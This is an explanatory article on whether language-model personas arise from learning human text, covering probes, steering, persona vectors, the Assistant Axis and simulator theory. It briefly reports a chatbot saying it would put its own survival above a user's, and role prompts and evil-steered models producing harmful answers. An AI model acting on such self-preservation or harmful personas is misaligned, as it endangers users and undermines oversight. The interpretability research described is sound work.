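# Do language models take on personas because they learn from human fiction and dialogue?

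## What is a persona in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. It can write text of any length by repeatedly picking a likely next piece and adding it. It can also write in the voices of many different people. A persona is a stable set of traits, values and style that a model can express and that makes its behavior consistent across situations. A common explanation is that models acquire personas because the text they learn from is full of real and invented people. One way to check this explanation is to study networks that learn from dice rolls or chess moves.

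If a language model continues a story that breaks off just after a smiling count has locked the door behind his guests, it will probably give the count something menacing to say. If the same model instead continues a letter to a county records office, followed by the first words of the reply, it will probably write as a clerk who regrets that the form lacks a signature. Only the input text differs between the two cases; the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training, are the same.

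Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, using OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. They used a character named Alex instead of the count and the clerk. One description said he acted "with intent to cause harm", and an opposite one said he was harmless. The model then continued from situations such as Alex finding his neighbor's lost wallet. In their example of an evil answer, Alex keeps the cash and returns the empty wallet.

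### From predictor to chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in two main phases. The first, pretraining, takes much longer. The network predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert in *Lecture 1* of a course on chatbot training.

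Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) reproduces an example in which Ministral-3-8B-Base, instructed to list three causes of World War I, wrote a homework-help web page with user numbers and timestamps.

Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers supply dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the weights until the Assistant gives the kind of replies they want. Lambert illustrates the difference by comparing how two models continued the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a chatbot built on that base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

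Both phases are publicly documented for Olmo 3, the family that includes Moskvoretskii and colleagues' model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining for the largest version and about 9 days of post-training. The gap is wider in tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion for pretraining the seven-billion-weight version and 45 billion for post-training, a ratio of roughly 130 to one. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Post-training includes fine-tuning, and researchers also fine-tune finished models to see what a few thousand examples will change.

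A network and the character it writes are different things. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. It makes sense to say that David wants the job, but hardly anyone would say that the network wants it. With a chatbot, the two are much easier to confuse, because the network writes the lines of a single character who says "I" and talks to the user. Marks and colleagues call this character the Assistant. They think it is sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant and risky to attribute them to the network, though they leave open whether the network has some agency of its own.

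The Assistant can appear even without post-training. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021, Askell and co-workers got a rudimentary assistant from a language model by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. The standard method of post-training trains the model only on the Assistant's words and uses the user's words as context, according to *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026).

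### Reading and changing what happens inside

A language model is a stack of layers. As it processes a text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Because the model's weights stay fixed after training while its activations change with each text, anything it infers about the current speaker must be represented in the activations.

The activations for one token define a point in a space with many dimensions. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the view most interpretability researchers work with, in which certain directions in this space represent certain properties. On this view, the further the point lies along a direction, the more strongly that property applies to the text.

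A probe is a simple classifier used to find such a direction. A linear probe multiplies the list of activations, *a*, entry by entry with a learned list of numbers, *θ*, and adds up the results. A high total counts as a yes. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9b to separate spam from ordinary email, and on those of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect dishonest answers. For the honesty probe, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly when it wasn't pressured to give a false answer, because otherwise the probe might have learned to detect ignorance instead of dishonesty.

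A probe that works establishes a correlation, as *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) points out, and not a causal influence. Spam could leave a trace in the activations that no later layer uses. Steering checks for this. The experimenter adds a direction to the activations while the model runs and watches whether its behavior changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use the rule

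*h* ← *h* + *c* · *μ* · *v* / ‖*v*‖

where *h* is the activations at one layer, *v* the chosen direction, ‖*v*‖ its length, *μ* the typical length of the activations at that layer, and *c* the strength of the push. With *c* = 0.1 the push is a tenth as long as the activations usually are. Too strong a push turns the output to nonsense, so they chose strengths that kept it coherent.

The best-known demonstration is *Golden Gate Claude*, a steered model that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in 2024. Its engineers had strengthened one direction in the model, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend ten dollars, and it was likely to describe the bridge if asked what it imagined it looked like.

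Anthropic found the bridge direction with a sparse autoencoder. Researchers use this tool because a single number in a model's activations rarely represents one concept; each contributes to many. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and maps 16,384 features of a Gemma model. A second, smaller network converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and must then rebuild the original activations from that list. A penalty keeps most features inactive. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it and look for what the passages share, often with another language model proposing the label. The labels are interpretations, and one way to test a label is to steer the model with its feature.

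Features can affect which character is speaking. *The Assistant in Disguise* describes a feature in Gemma-4B-IT, a small Google chatbot, that was active in about 4 percent of ordinary Assistant samples but in nearly all samples of generated stories and of three role-played characters. It was active in 45 percent of samples of a fourth character, a teacher named Jane, whose manner was already close to the Assistant's. Another character, an elven archivist named Lyra, had been adjusting her spectacles and smoothing her velvet robe, but when the experimenters turned the feature down, she introduced herself in the plain, friendly tone of a chatbot.

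### Competing definitions

Researchers have no agreed definition of a persona. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that the literature uses the word interchangeably with trait, role and character, and they leave the general definition open. In their experiments, they treat a persona as a behavioral disposition and define each one with a written description and a scoring guide. They study four personas: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

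In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) add a persona they designed to a model's pretraining text. They instead define a persona as the set of a speaker's hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across that speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends can still have a single persona, because their values stay the same and the persona and situation together predict their behavior.

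The papers came out a few months apart and share authors, but they classify cases differently. Moskvoretskii and colleagues count impoliteness as a persona, while Minder and colleagues would count it as at most one characteristic of a speaker, and perhaps not even that if the speaker is rude only to his brother. The dispositional definition is easy to apply because a judge can score any answer from 0 to 100 without a theory of where the disposition came from. The speaker-based definition is harder to measure, but it gives a reason for a network to represent personas at all, since a network can predict a speaker's text more easily if it represents what is constant about the speaker.

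Beckmann and Butlin use a stricter definition. For them, a persona is a stable profile that can be recognized on another occasion and interpreted as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Many passing roles may not meet this definition, and a profile that can't be interpreted psychologically does not. A commenter under the LessWrong forum post *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* proposed a broader definition that counts every distinct process that generates text, including "wikipedia article". The same commenter hesitated to include an automated weather station because, although its reports are easy to recognize, nothing about it is humanlike.

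Under any of these definitions, a persona is distinct from the request for it. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) explicitly distinguishes an instruction to be cruel from consistent cruelty across the model's responses, and aims to make the cruelty hard to elicit while leaving the instruction in place.

The weather station example complicates the question of whether personas need human writing, because the answer depends on how "persona" is defined. If a persona must have beliefs and values, a network trained only on dice rolls cannot have one, and no experiment could show otherwise. But if any process a network can recognize counts as a persona, then a network that can tell two dice apart has personas, and the claim becomes trivial. It helps to separate how a persona works from what it contains.

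### Five tests

The tests below concern how a persona works. They are meant to compare text, dice and chess by the same criteria, and none of the papers above proposes them as a set. In these tests, a source is whatever generated a stretch of training data, such as an author, a speaker, a chess player or a loaded die.

1. One hidden setting governs many behaviors.
2. The network can infer the setting from context.
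3. The setting can switch without any change to the weights.
4. The setting extends to situations in which the training data never showed that source.
5. An internal state carries the setting, and researchers can both read it and alter it.

Suppose a language model is continuing a ghost story narrated by a count, and the story includes a letter from a clerk at a records office. The clerk's persona combines caution, formality and a fondness for correct forms. These traits go together, so a model that has detected one of them from a few lines of the letter can predict the others. If the letter ends and the ghost story resumes, the model soon writes as the count.

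Extension is harder to achieve than inference or switching. A network could manage those two by storing what each writer tends to put after each phrase. That store would be useless if the clerk had to talk his way out of a burning building and no letter in the training data had ever put him in one. A network that keeps him in character there has learned something about him that is more general than his phrases. As for the internal state, a probe alone is not enough, because it can find a direction that correlates with the persona but doesn't influence behavior. Steering along that direction has to change the behavior as well, and it should change several behaviors together, because otherwise the direction may control only one habit.

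Human-like personas also have content, meaning beliefs, goals and a description of themselves. A model can have the mechanism of a persona with little of this content. In Golden Gate Claude, one setting affected its spending advice, its fiction and its account of its own appearance, but a fixation on a bridge is still not much of a character. A network that tracks dice could in principle do well on all five tests while having few or no beliefs or goals.

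The tests matter most when the training data has only one source. A network trained on rolls of a single loaded die that lands on six half the time should give six a probability of 1/2, whatever the earlier rolls were. The network acquires a lasting preference for six, which one might call a persona under a purely dispositional definition. But because there is only one die, the earlier rolls carry no information about which die is in play, and the network has no other die to switch to, so it can store the preference as a constant in its weights.

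If half of the training sequences instead come from a fair die, the probability of a six on the first roll is the average of 1/2 and 1/6, which is 1/3. If that roll is a six, the odds become three to one that the sequence comes from the loaded die, because the loaded die produces sixes three times as often as the fair one. The probability of another six then rises to 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/6 = 5/12. To predict this well, a network has to respond to evidence about which die produced the sequence, which the one-die network never had to do.

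Text can also have a single source, or nearly so. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) reports on separate copies of GPT-2, an early language model, that each learned from the works of one of eight authors. The model that had learned from an author always predicted that author's unseen text better than the other models did. Each model has a distinctive style, but the one that learned from L. Frank Baum, who wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, has no need to infer who is writing. It may still need to infer who is speaking, since Baum's novels are full of characters who talk. The number of sources therefore depends on whether one counts authors or speakers.

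### Language, human origin and many sources

Ordinary training text is language, people produced it, and it comes from a great many different sources. Any of these three properties could be responsible for personas. Data counts as produced by people here only if human behavior generated it, so the rolls of a simulated die don't count, even though a person wrote the program.

| Training data | Language | Human origin | Many sources |
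|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, books, forums | yes | yes | yes |
| One author's works | yes | yes | only the author's own characters |
| Chess games between people | no | yes | yes |
| Games of a chess program against itself | no | no | one program, perhaps at several stages of training |
| Rolls of many differently loaded dice | no | no | yes |
| Rolls of one die | no | no | no |
| Sums under several different rules | no | no | yes |
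| Sums under one fixed rule | no | no | no |

Dice rolls contain no language and don't come from people. If a network trained only on dice rolls keeps track of their source, then neither language nor human origin is necessary for tracking a source. If it fails, we can't tell which absence caused the failure. Human chess games also contain no language, but they do come from people, each with a level of skill and a style of play. Comparing them with games a program plays against itself can therefore help show whether human origin matters, provided that the program's games are varied enough to count as many sources.

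Text written by a language model does not fit neatly into any one row of the table. For example, a Qwen model wrote the passages that Minder and colleagues inserted into their pretraining data. That model had learned from human writing, so the passages still have an indirect human origin.

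## Why would learning to predict text produce characters?

Developers don't program characters into a language model, and pretraining rewards only good predictions of the next token. The usual explanation of why characters still appear starts with the fact that nearly every text has an author, and many also have speakers. These people differ from one another, but each stays roughly the same from one sentence to the next. A reader who can tell from the first page of a memoir that its author is vain will make better guesses about the second page. A network that detects the vanity will also predict the second page better, so training favors weights that detect it.

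### From traits to probabilities

A formula makes the argument exact:

P(next word | context) = Σₛ P(*s* | context) × P(next word | *s*, context)

Here *s* runs over the possible sources of the text. The last factor is the probability that a given source would continue with that word. The factor before it is the posterior, the probability that this source produced the text so far. The prediction is therefore an average of what the possible sources would write next, weighted by how likely each source is. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each source's prior, or how common it is, by the probability that it would have produced the text so far, then dividing by the total of these products over all sources.

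Suppose a story introduces a man selling a watch outside a train station. In the stories the network learned from, 20 percent of such men are crooks and the rest are honest. The man says he is only selling the watch because his mother is ill. A crook would say this with probability 0.6 and an honest man with probability 0.05. The probability that the man is a crook and says this is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the probability that he is honest and says it is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Given what he said, the probability that he is a crook is therefore 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75.

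The buyer then asks how old the watch is. A crook would lie with probability 0.7 and an honest man with probability 0.1. Before the remark about the mother, the predicted chance of a lie was 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. After it, the chance is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55. The remark had nothing to do with the watch's age, but it changes the prediction because both statements depend on the same hidden trait, the seller's honesty.

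Pretraining scores each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next, measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. A network that kept its prediction at 0.22 despite the remark would do worse, by an average of 0.37 bits, than one that raised it to 0.55. Over trillions of tokens, small penalties like this push the network toward inferring traits.

If the man lies about the watch's age, the odds that he is a crook rise from 3:1 to 21:1, because crooks lie seven times as often. When the model writes the story itself, it picks the man's next sentence at random according to its own predictions, and that sentence becomes part of the context. A lie that came up by chance makes further lies more likely, so the man can end up a crook even though nothing decided this in advance.

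The formula alone proves very little, because it is a law of probability that holds for any way of sorting texts into sources, even by the weekday on which the author was born. Sorting by honesty helps prediction because honesty persists through a text and affects many sentences. The formula also doesn't specify how a network would compute the prediction. Memorizing what follows each context wouldn't be enough to predict well, because most passages longer than a few sentences are new to the network, whereas a trait learned from one story can help it predict another. It is therefore plausible that networks represent traits, but experiments are needed to establish whether they do.

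### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tried the idea on an invented encyclopedia. Each article was a list of ten statements, such as "cats are mammals", by a single simulated author. Type A authors believed one set of statements, type B authors believed a different set, and type O authors believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. The three types were equally common. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network to predict them, without labeling the articles by author.

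When the trained network wrote articles, 31 percent were consistent with a type A author, 33 percent with type B, and 36 percent only with type O. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98 percent accuracy.

That may be about as well as anyone could do. Suppose the two sets of statements are the same size and don't overlap, and each token is one statement. Then a type O author's first five statements will all come from one set one time in sixteen, and even a perfect observer would mistake that author for type A or B. Type O authors write a third of the articles, so the best possible accuracy is about 98 percent.

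Andreas also changed the network's behavior by setting its internal state. When he started it from the average activations for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89 percent of the time. The network has no consistent view of cats across articles, but within an article it can keep to one author's beliefs. By the five tests above, the network infers a hidden setting, switches it without new weights, and carries it in a state that researchers can read and alter. The experiment doesn't test extension, because the articles had already shown the network the statements each type would make.

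Andreas describes human authors with a standard model from philosophy, in which beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something, and the intention leads to words. A language model is trained only on the words. He claims that language models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, and that these representations influence what the models write. One of his examples is an essay by someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, so a model that continues the essay well has to infer some of what else such a person would believe.

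Two experiments that Andreas reviews support the claim for real text. Radford and co-workers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single number in its activations distinguished positive from negative reviews with 92 percent accuracy, and fixing that number at an extreme value made the network write praise or complaints. Lin and co-workers asked language models questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 percent of the models' answers were true. This rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither of the last two prompts gave any information about the questions, so the change probably came from the kind of author each one suggested.

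Even so, Professor Smith got 42 percent of the questions wrong. Andreas says that experiments like these reveal only narrow slices of belief and desire, and he gives an example in which a version of GPT-3 contradicted itself. It wrote that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that the mother had always made it for them when they were a child.

### What fiction and dialogue add

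A product review usually has one author, whose attitude the network must infer from the wording. Plays, novels and conversations contain much more information about who is speaking and why.

Plays put a name before each line, and novels add tags such as "said Linda". These labels make it easier for the network to tell where one speaker stops and another begins, and to keep evidence about each one separate. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain that sample conversations use this convention to turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant. The prompt describes the chatbot and puts a name and a colon before each line, and the model continues the script with what a speaker of that description would plausibly say.

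Stories also state characters' motives. In the story that Marks and colleagues use, we learn that David has wanted the job for months, and then we read about the lukewarm reference he gives Linda. Seeing the motive alongside the behavior makes it easier to learn how one leads to the other. Andreas notes that hidden causes are hard to learn from unlabeled data, and suggests that even a few documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals might help. Novels contain something close to these annotations, though more for their characters than for their authors.

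A single story can contain very different people. If a miser and his generous sister argue about an inheritance, the topic, period and prose style are the same for both. A network that responded only to the document's general style would predict both characters' words badly. It would do better if it also tracked each character's traits separately and switched between them whenever the speaker changed.

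A story also has an implied author, the person whose taste and purposes it seems to reflect. Marks and colleagues point out that continuing the story about Linda and David requires modeling this author as well as the two characters. Suppose the villain of a children's adventure has an excellent plan. A network that modeled only the villain would predict that the plan succeeds, but the author will probably make it fail. The source in the formula then has two layers, a character and an author who decides what happens to the character.

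Nonfiction has these features too. Court transcripts name their speakers, and biographies state motives. Shanahan and colleagues list biographies, interview transcripts and newspaper articles alongside novels and screenplays as places where a model encounters characters. By this argument, then, fiction is useful but not essential.

### Simulator and simulacra

In *Simulators*, a 2022 LessWrong essay, the writer known as janus called a model like GPT-3 a simulator and the things it produces simulacra, which include characters and even the weather in a story. Earlier writers had mostly imagined AI as an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. Janus argued that a model like GPT-3 is none of these, although it can produce text in which any of them appears.

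Janus compares the network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does during an exam, but we attribute a wrong answer to the student, not to physics. In the same way, a character's goals belong to the character rather than to the network. A model trained only to predict can write characters with any goals, including an arsonist and a firefighter in the same scene. It can also write incompetent characters, because predicting a clumsy burglar accurately means predicting his mistakes.

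Scott Alexander writes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that a model that says it likes a user is writing what a friendly character would say, and that as Darth Vader it would threaten to destroy the user. He also retells a story from janus's essay in which someone asked GPT a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer and got a much better one. A poor answer can therefore come from the character in the text, even when the network could have given a good answer as a different character.

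Shanahan and colleagues build on janus's vocabulary but start from the more familiar idea of role play. They compare the model to a performer in improvised theater, because no script fixes its part in advance. At any point in a conversation, many characters are consistent with what the chatbot has said so far. They call this collection a superposition of simulacra and define it as a probability distribution over the possible characters, which makes it much the same as the posterior in the formula. They don't claim that the network explicitly represents each character.

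The game of twenty questions illustrates the difference between holding a distribution over possible objects and choosing one. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A language model can play without picking anything, as long as each yes or no is consistent with its earlier answers. If the other player gives up, the model names an object that fits those answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues add that a model could commit to an object by writing it down in hidden notes.

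Generating a reply several times can also help explain why a model said something false. A model that is making something up will give quite different answers. Shanahan and colleagues contrast this with a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Asked for the current champions, it would consistently name France, as a sincere and well-informed person would have in 2018. This makes the role-play account partly testable, though a consistent false answer would also fit the simpler explanation that the model's information is out of date.

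Their strongest claim is that a base model has no authentic voice behind its characters and that "it is role-play all the way down". They limit the argument to base models and say that post-training may blur the distinction between the simulator and the characters it simulates. Marks and colleagues extend the idea to chatbots in their persona selection model, crediting Andreas, janus and Shanahan among others.

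### Does a predictor have to simulate anything?

Several LessWrong writers objected to the word "simulator". Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, considers a prompt written like the opening of a news story about John McCain being seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub. After a few quick samples, Greenblatt estimated that the model was about 90 percent sure the text came from the satirical newspaper The Onion, but it presumably couldn't tell which Onion writer wrote it, or when. Its prediction covered many possible authors, whereas "simulation" suggests a single one. This is a fair complaint about the word, but it doesn't affect the formula, which already averages over sources.

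Greenblatt's other objection is more damaging, because it concerns the step from predicting text to writing it. A model could be altered to give a 1 percent chance, at every position, to a new token that never occurs in real text. This would raise its loss on real text by only about 0.0145 bits per token, so by the standards of pretraining it would be nearly as good as before. But a 1,000-token text written by the altered model would have a 99.996 percent chance of containing the new token. After the token appeared, the model could do anything without affecting its pretraining score, because no training text contains that token.

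The example is artificial, but it shows that low prediction error doesn't guarantee that a character will last through a long conversation. Greenblatt also mentions, tentatively, that models sometimes got stuck repeating themselves in long passages. The watch seller stays in character only if the model keeps predicting well on text it wrote itself.

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting people is harder than being one of them. A web page might list the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. Its author started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A network that reads from left to right gets the product first and would have to factor it to predict the primes, which is extremely hard. Yudkowsky also argues that a predictor has to foresee the specific mistakes that a person can make without noticing. A network that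 predicts a character well therefore needn't think the way the character does.

Some commenters replied that Yudkowsky's title makes a claim about what the networks are, while his examples concern only the task they are trained on. The examples do weaken the version of the simulator idea in which the network contains a working copy of each author's mind. But the argument from traits requires only that the network represent enough about the source to improve its predictions.

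Another objection to the simulator view is that it predicts some cases poorly. *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* presents model-written reviews of nonexistent films, attributed to characters known for their honesty. If the model were simulating honest people, one would expect them to admit that they had never heard of the film rather than review it.

The formula can explain this result. People rarely publish a review to say they don't know the film, so a text that starts as a review probably comes from a source that has seen it. The source here is whoever produces such documents, and the named character is only part of it. But this explanation comes after the fact. Someone who knew only that the character was honest would have predicted the opposite, so the theory is of little use for prediction until its user specifies the source.

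*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) reports a more direct test on a finished chatbot. The experimenters fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 artificial documents stating that Qwen3 holds a certain false belief. A model that merely predicts its character should give the false answer when told that it is Qwen3 and the true answer when told that it is Claude, a rival chatbot. When the belief was a harmless error about biochemistry, the model gave the false answer moderately more often as Qwen3 than as Claude. The effect was much smaller when the belief was an error that could hurt someone, about the conditions in which a toxic compound forms. When the experimenters put similar documents into the conversation instead of fine-tuning the model on them, it never adopted the false belief.

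The experimenters had thought a much stronger effect plausible, and they call the result negative. They conclude that the model behaves to some extent like a predictor of Qwen3, but that it is mostly better described as simply being Qwen3. They also note that the model may have taken "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to play that role. The test does not refute the main claim made by janus and by Shanahan and colleagues, since they were writing about base models, but it is a reason to check whether that claim holds for chatbots before applying it to them.

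The distinction between network and character doesn't depend on the word "simulate". One commenter under Greenblatt's post defended janus's terms because they keep the two apart, whereas talking only about prediction can lead people to ask whether GPT is an agent that wants to predict well. Another commenter, who had preferred "predictor" for similar reasons when helping to write the series of posts *Conditioning Predictive Models*, thought the disagreement was mostly about terminology. The watch seller illustrates the distinction under either term. After his remark about his mother, a good predictor gives a probability of 0.75 that he is a crook. That number describes the network's uncertainty, since the man himself knows whether he is a crook.

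### Which steps need human text?

A program chose the statements in Andreas's encyclopedia, and the network still inferred which type of author had produced them, so part of the argument works without human authors. That part needs only a mixture of sources that behave differently, each lasting long enough to leave evidence in the context. Janus used "simulator" for predictive models of any kind of data, including pixels and game states. Artificial sources have an advantage for research, because the experimenter can calculate the correct posterior and compare it with what a small network has learned.

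A program that prints rolls of loaded dice could supply some of what fiction and dialogue add. It could print a label before each die's rolls, just as a play prints a name before each line, or alternate between two dice within one sequence. But the dice couldn't supply stated motives, which require some kind of language and a source with motives to state. A chess program that plays to win might count as such a source.

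Characters that talk about themselves depend most heavily on human writing. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Shanahan and colleagues trace statements like this to the dialogue in the training text, where almost everyone who says "I" is a human with a vulnerable body and a limited life. A model that continues such dialogue will tend to write a speaker who wants to stay alive, unless its developers train it otherwise. A network trained on dice rolls could not learn from them that speakers fear death, even if it could estimate very precisely which die it was seeing.

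## How are characters represented inside the network?

Representing traits should help a network predict text, and the small network that Andreas trained on an invented encyclopedia did represent the encyclopedia's three types of author. Real text doesn't come with a list of what each author believed, so researchers who study full-sized models usually choose a trait, get the model to display it, and see how the activations change.

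### Making a persona vector

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Persona Vectors*. To find a vector for evil, an experimenter instructs a chatbot to be evil and asks it a set of questions, then asks the same questions with an instruction to be harmless. A second model scores the answers, and the experimenter discards any that don't follow the instruction. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the next step as a formula:

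*v* = (1/*n*₊) Σ *h*(*x*₊) − (1/*n*₋) Σ *h*(*x*₋)

Here *h*(*x*) is the average activation at one layer over all tokens of an answer *x*. The first sum runs over the *n*₊ answers that show the trait, and the second over the *n*₋ answers that show its opposite. The persona vector *v* is the difference between the two groups' averages.

Subtracting the averages removes whatever the two sets of answers have in common. Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers, which averaged (5, 3) for the evil answers and (1, 3) for the harmless ones. The second number might be the same because both sets discuss lost wallets. It cancels, and the persona vector is (4, 0).

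The experimenter can then steer the model by adding or subtracting *v*. In one example from *PERSONA* (2026), a model's answers scored 63 out of 100 for inventiveness without steering. Adding *v* raised the score to 88, adding twice as much raised it to 96, and subtracting *v* lowered it to 42.

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen and colleagues found vectors for seven traits in two small chatbots. They concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and also studied optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humor. When they fine-tuned the chatbots on narrow sets of bad examples, they could use the vectors to predict how the models' personalities would change, and could control the change by steering. Marks and colleagues add that instructions and examples in the conversation move a model along the same vectors as training does. A trait therefore seems to have a representation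 that several causes can act on. With a sparse autoencoder, Chen and colleagues could also break evil down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. These features also respond to pretraining documents about those things.

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to prevent unwanted changes. The developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterward (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*). Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't need to change as much to produce it.

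The method doesn't work for every trait. Zeng and colleagues tried 53 traits on two open models. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were weak by default but grew stronger with steering, 24 were already strong, and one resisted steering. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write evil answers, so there was nothing to average into a vector. But a vector taken from a fine-tuned copy of that model worked on the original, so failing to extract a vector doesn't mean the model lacks a representation of the trait.

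### A map of 275 roles

A persona vector isolates one trait, whereas Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared whole roles. With the help of a Claude model, they listed 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle and ghost, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. Three chatbots (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) then answered the same 240 questions, including one about how they viewed people who take credit for others' work, under each instruction, so each chatbot gave 1,200 answers per role. For each role, the researchers averaged the chatbot's activations over the answers that stayed in character, which let them represent the role as a point in activation space.

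Lu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Although the space has thousands of dimensions, only 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 percent of the variation among roles. In ordinary chatbot replies, however, these directions accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the reply's topic and wording.

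The first component ran from fantastical characters, such as a bard, a ghost and a leviathan, to roles close to the Assistant's, such as a reviewer and a consultant. Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role aligned with this component in each model, and these measurements correlated across roles at above 0.92 for every pair of models. The later components were less consistent. In Qwen and Llama, the second seemed to run from collective beings like a swarm to individuals like a teenager, but in Gemma it seemed to run from informal to systematic roles.

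When the chatbots answered the questions as themselves, their activations were almost at one end of the first component and far from either end of the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis directly, by subtracting the average activation for fully played roles from the average activation for ordinary answers.

Steering along this axis changed who the chatbot claimed to be. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it named the company that developed it. Steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Prompts that assigned the chatbots a harmful role got harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time, and steering toward the Assistant lowered that rate considerably. Lu and colleagues also cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent, without lowering scores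 on four tests of ability, by intervening only when the activations fell below a chosen point on the axis.

Since the axis came from finished chatbots, post-training might have created it. To check, Lu and colleagues used the axis to steer two base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant end made the models speak more often as therapists and consultants and less often as people with a religious purpose. Such a specific effect would be hard to explain if post-training had created the axis from nothing.

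The researchers also ran the finished Gemma's answers through the base version of Gemma and found nearly identical principal components. This is weaker evidence because both versions processed the same text, and a bard's answers differ from a reviewer's in subject and vocabulary as well as character.

Lu and colleagues then tracked the chatbots' positions on the axis through conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the users. The chatbots stayed near the Assistant end when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They moved away from it when the user was emotionally vulnerable or wanted to discuss the chatbot's own nature. The user's latest message predicted the chatbot's position fairly well, but did not predict well how far it had moved since its previous reply. This "persona drift" may therefore come more from what the user keeps asking than from earlier drift building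 on itself.

Coding doesn't always keep a model in character, though. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long automated coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially. In checks of up to 1,500 steps, some models drifted almost immediately and one barely changed.

Characters at a similar distance from the Assistant can behave differently. In Lu and colleagues' tests, an angel and a demon lay about equally far along the axis, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

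### How early the vectors appear

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when persona vectors form, using 17 checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-3-7B taken between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens into pretraining. At each checkpoint they tried to make vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behavior, using the descriptions of Alex in place of instructions. They then used each vector to steer the checkpoint it came from as it continued 20 neutral situations, and a judge model scored the continuations.

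The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22 percent of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. After 21 billion tokens, the model completed a sentence about how Alex would deal with business competitors. It wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. When the evil vector was added, the model wrote that Alex concluded he had to kill them.

Adding any large enough vector might disturb a model this early in training, so the experimenters also tried random vectors of the same length. In another control, they shuffled the evil and harmless labels on the answers before subtracting. Neither control changed the scores much, while the real vectors changed them 3 to 10 times as much.

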